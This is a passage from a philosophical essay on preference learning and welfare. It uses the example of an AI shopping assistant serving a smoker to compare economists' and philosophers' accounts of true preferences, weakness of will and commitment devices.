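Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of the critique but thinks that economists can still rank options by a person's own standards. She starts from a dilemma. If people already have corrected preferences, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against one of them, which is hard to believe of someone puzzling over the Allais gambles. If people would have those preferences only under better conditions, it is unclear why the preferences should represent their views now.

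Thoma responds by no longer treating preferences as basic. Like Bernheim, she thinks that people form them when they have to choose, and she bases welfare on the direct desires behind them, such as desires for calm, health or company. On her account, an option is better for someone if it serves that person's direct desires better overall. When two of a person's well-informed choices conflict, it is probably because those desires are too imprecise to fix a single ranking. Thoma uses this account to defend Bernheim and Rangel's incomplete ranking, and concludes that the critique gives economists no sufficient reason to stop ranking options altogether.

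On this view, gum and cigarettes are unranked for the well-informed smoker because there is nothing more to find out. The assistant would correct her false beliefs and let her choose each time. The standard is still accurate belief, and Sunstein's difficulty about separating ends from means remains. Thoma also raises a doubt about accuracy. If liberals defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, why not defer to people who are wrong about the means? An assistant that deferred about means would keep buying filtered cigarettes for a woman who thinks the filter makes them harmless.

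### Judging choices without true preferences

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) came to accept part of the critique, agreeing that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want policies to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", did need an inner agent to do the judging. People often form their preferences on the spot. If a cafeteria steers someone towards fruit, she may be pleased with the fruit, but she might have been just as pleased with cake if she had been steered towards that. We therefore can't tell from her approval which was better for her.

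Hausman still thinks some choices are mistakes. His friend Mary, who is close to being diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in it and what it might do to her. Hausman declines to say which preference is truly hers, because she might be a disciplined person who slipped or a repressed epicure who has not shaken off a strict upbringing. He calls her choice a mistake because it could be expected to harm her, judging by general rules about what is good for people. To justify displaying fruit more prominently, he needs only the premises that fruit is healthier, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important advantage.

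This is an openly substantive standard. Because such rules are false of some people, Hausman thinks they support gentle measures but are a questionable basis for coercion. An assistant that followed his view would list the gum first and the cigarettes further down, and would deliver whichever the smoker picked. The smoker might dispute his third premise if smoking is how she spends time with her sister. This ordering may also be less gentle than it looks, because a cafeteria customer can still see the cake, but a smoker who lets an assistant fill her basket may never look at the second page, where the cigarettes are.

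### More options, whatever she chooses

Infante and colleagues suggest looking for a criterion that respects choices without referring to any preferences behind them. Sugden had already proposed one in 2004, and he defends it in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). As Thoma explains, his opportunity criterion ranks sets of options and never the options themselves. If set A contains everything in set B and something more, then

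A is better for the person than B, whatever she picks

Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner, and each citizen must be able to see that a proposal is in her own interest. A citizen may know that her choices vary with the time of day or the layout of the shop and still want public officials to respect them.

By this criterion, a shop that sells both gum and cigarettes is better for the smoker than a shop that sells only one of them. The criterion does not rank the gum-only shop against the cigarette-only shop. An assistant built on it would offer her both products, add patches if it could find them, and never remove anything for her own good. It needs no error model because it does not try to infer what she really wants.

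But the criterion doesn't settle some of the assistant's other decisions. Joe has the same opportunities whether the cafeteria puts the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. It also doesn't determine which product the assistant should list first, or what it should send when the smoker is too busy to choose.

The standard now lies in how choice is valued. Nussbaum lists the opportunities that matter, whereas Sugden's criterion counts any added option as a gain, even a tenth brand of cigarettes. That is plausible for most shopping, but less so for someone who would prefer to have no cigarettes within reach. Suppose a smoker asks the assistant at breakfast to refuse any order for cigarettes that evening. She has fewer options in the evening if it agrees, but fewer at breakfast if it doesn't offer this service. Applying the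 criterion requires deciding which loss counts, and she wants the service because she doesn't regard the evening option as a benefit.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask what a good assistant does instead of what the smoker wants. They accept that a reward function can be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But an assistant that helps someone with everything for years will meet preferences that change, conflict or have gaps, so they would align it with the standards that suit its role. They argue that developers already do something like this, without describing it that way, when they ask raters which chatbot answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which one the raters want for themselves.

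A good assistant, on their account, admits that it is unsure what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and other people's values.

These norms can conflict when the smoker asks for a carton. If she faces a hard choice between comfort and health, the assistant should answer her questions and buy the cigarettes. If the request goes against her values, the assistant might ask her to reconsider. To tell these cases apart, it needs an error model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base this model on resource rationality and give more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. The assistant must therefore still infer preferences, even though they are no longer its final target.

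They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, and the result will depend on whose objections count most. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a system that can write copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might have a veto. Smokers, their families, doctors and shopkeepers could all claim a stake in an assistant that buys cigarettes, and if families had a veto, the assistant might never buy any.

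Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect different systems to follow different norms. The smoker could have a shopping assistant that fills any lawful order and a coach that holds her to her plan to quit. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to find out what she really prefers, though she would still have to decide each evening which one to use.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of agreement further. It starts from contractualism, which bases moral principles on what the people affected could agree to. This is appealing because no party simply imposes its view on the others. Working out an ideal agreement for every decision would take too many resources, so the paper proposes that AI systems use less demanding approximations suited to the situation. A grocery assistant might normally follow a rule to deliver lawful goods to adults,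 and reason about what people would agree to only in unusual cases.

An approximation needs a target, and one candidate in the proposal is the solution nobody could reasonably reject. At breakfast, the smoker might reject a rule that lets her buy cigarettes at night, and at night she might reject a rule that stops her. Whoever decides which objection is reasonable is applying a prior standard, much as an economist does when deciding which of the smoker's choices is a mistake.

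*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the programme beyond AI systems to institutions, and proposes "thick" models of value for both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "thick" for concepts such as health, which both describe and evaluate, unlike a bare ranking of options. A system with a concept of health could represent why the smoker wants gum in the morning, but it would also start with an assumption about what counts as being well.

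*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that contractualist and similar approaches bring in more people's values without dealing explicitly with how those values change. Suppose everyone agrees that the assistant should list gum first, and after a year the smoker no longer wants cigarettes. The rule may have helped her do what she had always meant to do, or it may have replaced her taste with one that other people preferred. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do discuss such changes, and say that a good assistant lets a person's values grow without manipulating them, but they acknowledge that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The people who agreed to list gum first would therefore also have to agree on which changes are legitimate.

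## Is the missing premise a fact about the mind or a standard for it?

People who negotiate an assistant's norms still need to know what the smoker wants, and they can't infer it from her choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise "normative" and present their theorem as an instance of the old problem in ethics of deriving what ought to be from what is. If they are right, an engineer who supplies the premise takes a side on how people should live. If the premise is instead a fact about how minds work, psychologists could discover it and the engineer could look it up.

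### Hume's passage

The problem comes from a paragraph in book 3 of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complains that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wants them to explain how it can follow from others that are "entirely different from it". He thinks this small precaution would overturn all the common systems of morality.

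Readers disagree about how much Hume meant to rule out. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the standard view was that he denied only that "is" statements can logically entail an "ought" statement. In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre objected that Hume himself moves from "is" to "ought". For example, Hume classes fasting and self-denial as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to those who practise them and to others. Some readers have since taken the is-ought passage as a challenge that Hume thought he could meet.

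Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, argues that Hume rules out any legitimate inference from "is" to "ought", including merely probable ones. Hume asks for an explanation in much the same words he used earlier in the *Treatise* to ask for the reasoning behind our conclusions about causes and effects, which he clearly thinks nobody can provide. As for fasting, Qu replies that Hume relies on a further moral premise, that harmful and disagreeable traits are vices, so he derives his "ought" from an "is" and another "ought", which his own rule allows.

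### Three gaps between the diary and the shopping

An assistant who reads the smoker's diary and then does her shopping has to make up to three inferences: from her behaviour to what she wants, from what she wants to what she ought to want, and from either of these to what the assistant should do for her.

The theorem concerns only the gap between behaviour and wants. A statement of what a person wants describes her, though Armstrong and Mindermann treat her reward function as Hume's "ought". A tobacco company and a doctor could both accept that she wants to smoke, and the company would send her a coupon for cigarettes while the doctor sent her a leaflet on quitting. On Qu's account, Hume's "ought" judgements motivate whoever makes them. Judging fasting to be a vice, for example, brings a distaste for it. A belief about someone else's wants need not motivate anybody.

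This gap is more like the one between any set of data and the theories that fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann also express the difficulty as a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

An observer needs P(p), the prior probability of each planner, to work out how probable the woman's policy π is under a reward function R. Suppose the only possible planners are the greedy one and the anti-greedy one, which does whatever she likes least. Seeing her smoke then multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by P(greedy) / P(anti-greedy). If one person in a thousand is anti-greedy, the factor is 999. The observer can't get this figure from her behaviour, but it is a claim about how people's minds work rather than how they should live.

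Armstrong and Mindermann define normative assumptions to include beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Beliefs about likelihood are factual. A learner may not need to know what counts as rational, though that does sound like a standard, because an accurate description of how the woman plans would be enough, whether or not anyone calls her planning rational.

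Armstrong and Mindermann also note that judgements of rationality vary. In 1984, for instance, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that any division of behaviour into planner and reward function would contain information about the culture and personality of whoever made it. This is good evidence that people can't infer preferences from behaviour alone. It doesn't show that there is no fact to find, since people from different cultures also disagree about factual questions such as what causes disease.

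Hume's problem does arise at the other two gaps. Even if the assistant knew for certain that the woman wanted to smoke, it would not follow that she ought to want to, though natural law theorists and Hume's followers disagree about this step. Nor would it follow that the assistant should buy the cigarettes. That conclusion needs a rule such as "give people what they want", which is modest but still an "ought".

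### Wants as psychological states

A realist about wants thinks wants are states of a person, much as a stored number is a state of a calculator. Behaviour is one source of evidence about those states, and there may be others. On this view, the missing premise is an ordinary hypothesis in psychology, and the theorem shows only that we cannot test it using behaviour alone.

Response times may not show whether the smoker prefers to smoke or is giving in to temptation. People usually take longer to choose between two things they value almost equally, so if the smoker reaches for the packet at once, the pull towards it is probably strong. But a woman who values abstaining and is strongly tempted can feel the same net pull towards a cigarette as one who simply prefers to smoke. If response times depend only on the net pull, both women will take the same time to choose.

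Response times would be more useful if temptation acted faster than judgement. The tempted woman should then smoke more when someone hurries her and less when she has to wait ten minutes, while the other woman should change much less. Such an experiment could show that two processes drive the tempted woman's choice, but not that the slow one contains what she wants and the fast one interferes with it. The theorem also applies to response times if an "action" includes how long she takes over it.

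Evidence from inside the brain is different because it concerns how the behaviour comes about. For example, investigators could rule out the indifferent planner by finding that the woman's brain compares the options and that altering the comparison changes what she does.

The negated pair, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans against her own wants, is harder to refute. Suppose investigators find a signal in her brain that is high for cigarettes and makes her likely to smoke. They could call the signal her liking for cigarettes, or they could call it her dislike of cigarettes and say that the rest of her brain makes her pursue whatever she dislikes. Both descriptions fit the same signal and wiring. Evolution gives no reason to prefer either, because natural selection acts on behaviour, and both predict the same behaviour.

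Most people would reject the second description, with good reason. Part of what makes a state a want is that it tends to bring about the thing wanted. This premise is part of what "want" means, not a discovery about the woman's brain or a view about how she should live. The realist therefore needs at least one premise like this before measuring anything, and some philosophers think the meaning of "want" contains much more.

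### Charity

In the twentieth century, several philosophers asked what it would take to interpret a complete stranger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the question from W. V. Quine to Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, and discusses the worry that no interpretation is uniquely correct.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines a man called Karl. We know every physical fact about him, including how he would move in any circumstances and what every particle in his body is doing, but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, not how anyone could find this out in practice. The observer's lack of data, which causes the problem in the theorem, is therefore not an issue here.

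Lewis answers that common sense contains a theory of persons, and that a set of beliefs and desires counts as Karl's only if it more or less conforms to that theory. Two of its principles matter most for desires. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that no action open to him has higher expected utility than the one he takes. The Principle of Charity requires him to believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. By "ought" Lewis means ought in our opinion, and he defends this by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold.

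The crude form of charity gives Karl our own desires. The improved form allows for his history. It requires some shared set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. Someone who thinks filtered cigarettes are harmless can therefore share our concern for health and still want them. The match need only be approximate because upbringing affects basic values too; for example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

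Davidson similarly wanted the interpreter to read the stranger as consistent, mostly right about the world and "a lover of the good", with the interpreter judging all three. In Dennett's version, the "intentional stance", we predict what something will do by working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and then expecting it to act accordingly.

Charity has to require more than consistency, as the degenerate explanations of the smoker's behaviour show. The anti-greedy explanation breaks the Rationalization Principle, since it makes everything she does the worst thing she could do by her own reward function. But the greedy explanation, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does, satisfies the principle. So does the indifferent one, because when every reward is 0, every action ties for best. Armstrong and Mindermann note that neither of these attributes any regret to her.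 Charity about the content of her wants rules them both out, because other people do value some things, but they don't value performing exactly the actions this woman performs.

This kind of charity need not include a judgement that the wants it attributes to Karl are reasonable. An interpreter who thought human beings much too fond of sugar could still expect Karl to like it. We could restate the improved principle as the claim that Karl's basic values resemble other people's, which is a generalisation about people that a realist could accept. The difficulty is explaining how anyone first learned what other people want. If they learned it by interpreting people, they already needed charity. If they started from their own wants, which they may know in some other way, they still had to assume that other people were like them.

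Colin McGinn rejects the demand for charity altogether. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology* (1986), he argues that if Davidson were right about belief, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise, which he thinks absurd. A similar objection about wants would need a person whose wants were nearly all senseless. Parfit's man, who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, is not such a person, since he minds pain on the other six days. We can attribute one strange want to him because so many of his others are familiar.

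Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) makes more allowance for unusual individuals. In a mass-produced calculator, a certain electronic state means that a particular number is in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. The state may do something else in a defective calculator, but Lewis thinks the calculator still stores the same number. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that works as a desire for fame in most people, even if nothing in his own conduct suggests it.

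The smoker might be a similar case. Perhaps a certain brain state leads most people to see doctors, eat vegetables and give up cigarettes, and counts as a desire for health on the best account of human beings in general. If she is in that state, she wants to be healthy, although she seldom acts on that desire. A brain scan could then matter as much to an interpretivist as to a realist. Lewis admits, however, that it may be unclear which kind someone belongs to. If we compared her only with other heavy smokers, we might interpret the same state differently.

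His principles can also conflict. If she smokes on 27 evenings out of 30, the Rationalization Principle supports the interpretation that she wants to smoke, while charity supports the interpretation that she wants to be well. Lewis mentions the "confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible case in which several compromises between the principles are equally good, so there is no fact about which is right. He does not accept that this could happen with interpretations that satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved to him that two such interpretations could differ about a person's wants, he would conclude that we had overlooked a principle.

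*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a different objection: on one reading of the principles, anything Karl does confirms them, so they add nothing to our understanding of him. This is a fair complaint about rationalization without charity, because an interpreter who may attribute any desire can find a good reason for any movement. John Broome makes a related argument against consistency itself.

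### Maurice's circle

Hume thought a want is never unreasonable in itself, only when it comes with a false judgement. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who put no limits on preference, from moderate ones, who accept that no single preference is irrational but think that some combinations are. The moderate Humean's best example of a limit is transitivity. Broome argues that transitivity limits nothing unless we also judge some preferences individually.

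His example is Maurice, whose choices Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out with their reasons.

| On offer | Maurice's choice | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home, Rome | Home | Sightseeing in cities bores him |
| Rome, mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering, home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

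Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. These preferences break transitivity, but his reasons make sense. The natural defence is that "home" stands for two outcomes, because staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down mountaineering. His full ranking is home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, then home with cowardice, so his preferences don't form a circle.

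Unfortunately, the same defence works for everyone. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If "Fiat when Volkswagen was available" counts as a separate outcome, his preferences are no longer circular either.

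Any circle of this sort disappears if each option is labelled with the alternative turned down for it. Three choices between pairs then involve six different outcomes, each appearing only once. Transitivity only constrains choices that share outcomes, so these three cannot violate it.

Broome concludes that somebody has to say which differences count. One rule treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another allows any description, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Under either rule, cowardice may count and Herb's dislike may not. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, so a moderate Humean can't accept either.

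The greedy explanation of the smoker uses the same device as Herb's defence. Its reward function gives a separate value to each action in each situation, so her choices never contradict each other. A designer who wants the learner to detect a conflict has to make the reward depend on the cigarette and not on the hour. A designer who chooses the inputs this way has already answered Broome's question, perhaps without realizing it.

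### Replies to Broome

James Dreier replied in 1996 that Maurice's own attitudes can supply the limit. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that the test uses a choice Maurice could never face in practice, between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down only Rome. If he would rather stay at home, then staying at home after turning down mountaineering bothers him because of how it relates to the mountains, and his circular preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or doesn't care about that relation, they are irrational.

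Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, and she stays at home instead of visiting Rome only because she gets homesick there when she knows she could have stayed. She would probably rather ski than stay at home whatever else was available, so she fails Dreier's test, although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every pair of labelled outcomes, but there would soon be too many pairs. Three options give 6 labelled outcomes and 15 pairs, and ten give 90 and 4,005.

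Mamou's own reply is that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, as Leonard Savage's version of the theory assumes. How people represent their options is then a question for a separate theory, and the moderate Humean can answer it without condemning any preference. On this view, the missing premise is a fact about Maurice, whether he cares about being a coward.

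The reply that protects Maurice also protects Herb, because Herb really does hate buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. We can still criticise Herb for letting this feeling get in the way of the returns he wants. We need to know his goal to make that criticism, but we don't need transitivity.

Broome's rule has trouble with harder cases. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we have to know whether it is rational for him to care about feeling silly, which is what the rule was supposed to settle. Filipović would rather leave outcomes undivided and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life, perhaps in investing but not in planning holidays. A designer would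 then have to decide whether the evening cigarette is more like an investment or a holiday.

Broome's argument is sound for preference learning. A learner can't use consistency to detect errors until someone has decided which differences between outcomes matter. If the differences that matter are the ones the person cares about, psychologists could in principle discover them, but the learner will then find very few inconsistencies. To find more, it needs a standard for what is worth caring about.

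### What would decide between the two answers

Suppose neuroscientists found something like the calculator's register, a signal for each option that predicted people's choices in new situations, and that altering the signal changed those choices. Suppose they also found a few people in whom the signal was highest for things nobody else could see any point in. Most of us would probably say that these people had strange wants. That judgment would count against the view that a person's wants must seem reasonable to an interpreter, but Lewis could accept it, because he identifies a state by what it does in most members of the kind.

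We could separate Lewis's view from the realist's only with a whole species whose best-confirmed wants all seemed pointless to us. A realist would say that these were still wants, while Lewis would have to say that we had misinterpreted the species or that it had no wants. It is hard to think of an experiment that could settle this, but a learner that studies only humans doesn't need to settle it. On either view, it should start by assuming that a new person wants roughly what other people want, and revise that assumption as it gets evidence about her.

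The answers differ more for a person with two such signals. One might govern what the smoker buys in the evening, and the other what she plans at breakfast and regrets the next day. Measurement could show how strong each signal is, where it comes from and when it prevails. If investigators knew all of that and still disagreed about which signal reflected what she really wants, more scans would not settle the disagreement. A realist could simply report that she has two wants, but an assistant placing a single order for her would need a reason to act on one of them.

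## Weakness of will and the choice between two conflicting wants

An assistant might act on what the smoker wants at breakfast because she thinks that want is the better one. If so, the evening cigarette goes against her judgement, and the assistant follows that judgement by leaving cigarettes off the order. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly does what she thinks is worse. Most philosophers now accept that people do, but they disagree about how it happens and whether the judgement should always override the conflicting want.

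### Judgements and resolutions

Donald Davidson gave the standard modern definition of weakness of will, or akrasia, in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). A person acts akratically when she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The definition doesn't mention temptation or pleasure. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges it better to stay in bed, because one night won't matter and getting up would spoil his sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. Here the akratic act is the healthy one, so a learner can't find akrasia by looking for unhealthy choices.

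Davidson also held two principles that seem to make akrasia impossible. The first is that if a person judges one action better than another, she wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do it more and thinks she is free to do either, she will do it intentionally if she does either one intentionally. To escape the contradiction, he distinguished the judgement that abstaining is better all things considered from the plain judgement that abstaining is better. The first is only about which action a body of reasons supports, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, and it doesn't commit the smoker to the second. The akratic smoker thinks that her reasons favour abstaining but still makes the plain judgement that smoking is better. Her fault is that she breaks a rule of rationality, which is to do whatever all her relevant reasons, taken together, favour.

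If Davidson is right, "she acted against her own judgement" is an incomplete description, because she also acted on another of her own judgements. A learner that keeps the judgement she acted against and discards the one she acted on is relying on Davidson's rule.

Richard Holton thinks this definition describes the wrong failing. In *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), he argues that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to hold out against inclinations she expects to have later. The two accounts differ on some ordinary cases.

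| The smoker's evening | Akratic (Davidson) | Weak-willed (Holton) |
|---|---|---|
| She has resolved to abstain, still thinks she should, and smokes | Yes | Yes |
| She has resolved to abstain, decides at nine that tonight is an exception, and smokes | No | Yes, if she gave in too easily |
| She thinks she should abstain, has never resolved to, and smokes | Yes | No |

Any learner that relies on Davidson's definition cannot detect weakness of will on the second evening, because temptation has changed her judgement and her choice at nine o'clock does not conflict with it.

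Holton's account covers that evening, but it needs a standard for when someone gives up a resolution "too easily". He suggests that a person should hold firm when facing the temptation the resolution was meant to defeat, and may reconsider when circumstances have changed so much that it no longer serves its purpose. A smoker who learns that she has a month to live can drop her resolution to quit without weakness. The case of a smoker who has lost her job is less clear.

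### The case for the long-run want

Economists usually settle the conflict with the long-run criterion, which judges each choice by the preferences a person has when all its consequences are still in the future. In the usual model, the person multiplies every later benefit by a factor φ below 1 whenever the cost is immediate, and the criterion sets φ to 1. (Economists write φ as β, the letter used above for the rationality parameter.)

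In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment on gym attendance, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) estimate that φ was 0.55 on average among the gym members they studied, who valued the later health benefits of a visit at $9.66. Suppose that on a wet Tuesday one of them would pay $7 to avoid the effort of going. The week before, she wanted to go, because $9.66 is more than $7. On the day, the benefit counts for only 0.55 × $9.66, or $5.31, so she stays at home. By the long-run criterion she has lost $2.66, but by her preferences on Tuesday she has saved $1.69. Carrera and colleagues use the long-run criterion, which they call "common but not uncontroversial".

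One argument for calling the woman's choice to stay home on Tuesday a mistake is that on every earlier day, she would have ranked the visit above staying home. But she didn't have to make the effort on those days, and it is easy to favor a plan when the effort comes later.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a deeper reason in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move her, while a willing addict is glad to have it. Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict identifies with one of these desires and so makes it more truly her own. If he is right, an assistant that withholds the cigarettes from an unwilling smoker but delivers them to a willing one respects what each of them wants, and it doesn't have to claim that health is good for them.

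Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still a desire. If the smoker wants not to be moved by her craving, she might also wish she were less anxious about her health, and this third-order desire would oppose the second-order one. Stopping at the second level therefore needs a justification. Frankfurt later replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, but the commitment the smoker makes every morning no longer feels decisive by the evening.

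### When the judgement is the mistake

Antonio Rangel and Bernheim declined to favour either moment, so they leave gum and cigarettes unranked. In a 2018 survey of the field, Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky describe a view that reverses the usual one: people may appreciate an experience properly only while they are having it, and think about it too abstractly when they plan ahead. If so, the woman misjudges the cigarette at breakfast. Even if this view is wrong, the same two choices fit both it and the usual view, so we can't tell from the choices alone which one is the mistake.

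Letting the assistant imitate whoever is choosing at the time doesn't help. Bernheim points out that advice to a planner would then depend on when the planner acts, which is odd if the inconsistency comes from a struggle with self-control. For the same woman and the same evening, the assistant would buy gum if it ordered at nine in the morning and cigarettes if it ordered at nine in the evening.

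The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that acting against one's own judgement can be the better choice. Her best-known case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to report Jim. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Huck blames his own weakness. On Arpaly's reading, his time with Jim on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, and he responds to Jim's humanity even though his explicit beliefs don't account for it.

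To a learner that sees only resolutions, acts and regrets, Huck looks like the smoker. A third case could belong to either side.

| | Smoker | Huck | Woman who skips meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves | To abstain | To report Jim | To eat nothing until evening |
| Does | Smokes | Protects Jim | Eats lunch |
| Feels afterwards | Regret | That he has done wrong | Shame |
| What most people would call the mistake | The cigarette | The resolution | Lunch or the resolution, depending on her health |

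Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the learner can fit each record either way. It can treat the resolution as what the person wants and the act as weakness, or the act as what she wants and the resolution as a product of bad upbringing, illness or fear. A learner that treated regret as evidence of a mistake would conclude that Huck wanted Jim caught. Huck notices that regret is no guide, since he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

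Defenders of the reflective want have a good reply to this case. Huck's lie is better because of what it does for Jim, but a preference learner is supposed to find out what Huck wants. Perhaps he really did want to report Jim, and an assistant should have refused, for Jim's sake, to help him do it.

That reply doesn't work for another of Arpaly's cases, in which the benefit goes to the person who acts. Emily believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. She feels restless and sad in the programme, and one day she quits on impulse, thinking herself irresponsible. But the work doesn't suit her talents or interests, and her restlessness had been a response to this. Quitting serves what she cares about better than her judgement did. Emily would probably have endorsed quitting if she had noticed these things, but appealing to that replaces her actual judgement with a better-informed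 one, so it no longer supports siding with people's actual judgements against their impulses.

### Paying to restrict a later choice

People sometimes pay to limit their own future choices, and economists often treat this as evidence for the long-run view. Someone who expects to choose well later has no reason to give up options or risk a penalty.

Carrera and colleagues tested the inference with 1,248 members of a gym. They offered each person a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if she visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, but 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit offer at random, it increased visits by an average of 3.5 among people who had wanted it and 4 among people who had not.

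The researchers then offered $80 on condition that the person visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. About three in ten accepted. Nearly half of those who took a contract to go more often also took the one to go less often at the same threshold. A single worry about self-control can't explain both choices. Misreading the offers doesn't explain them either, because people who expected to go often rated their chances high under the contracts to go more and low under the contracts to go less. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people value unfamiliar contracts with considerable random error, and may also feel some pressure to accept what an experimenter offers.

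In another part of the experiment, the researchers told some members that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will come. This made those members more aware of their own inconsistency and less likely to take a contract to go more often. Of those who took the 12-visit contract, 35% missed the target. Even by the long-run criterion, which uses the preferences the contracts were supposed to serve, people who accepted the contracts lost between $7.91 and $18.69 each on average, depending on the target.

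John, in *When Commitment Fails*, reports a similar result for savings. Low-income bank clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% broke the plan and lost money. She suggests that many of them knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to make them stick to the plan.

The gym experiment contains better evidence of a conflict between what members want now and what they will want later. A member who expects to visit 8 times, and is content with that number, should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would give up more than $8 for it, she must also value the incentive to go more often. By this measure, members valued each additional future visit at $1.78.

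The evidence from phones is stronger, because people had time to change their minds. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen subset could set daily limits for each app, which in most cases they could not override immediately. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks of the experiment. The subset's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

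For three weeks, a second randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues combine both findings in a model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

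The researchers reply to Carrera and colleagues that their participants kept renewing a familiar limit rather than accepting a strange contract once. People who used the limits also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down. This is convincing evidence that the conflict exists. But the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect the feature alone would have had less effect.

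The 31% depends on which choices count, as does Chaloupka and colleagues' estimate of what smokers lose, because Allcott and colleagues define self-control problems as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. Someone who trusted the later choices could conclude instead that people plan too little time on their phones, by the same 48 minutes.

Measures of well-being might provide independent evidence about which of the two wants to favor. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that the payments raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. People concentrated better and felt less distracted, but their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The time limits raised the index by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. These results mildly support the advance choices,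 though the experiment was short and took place at the start of the pandemic. Participants also differed widely. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and in the model's estimates, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

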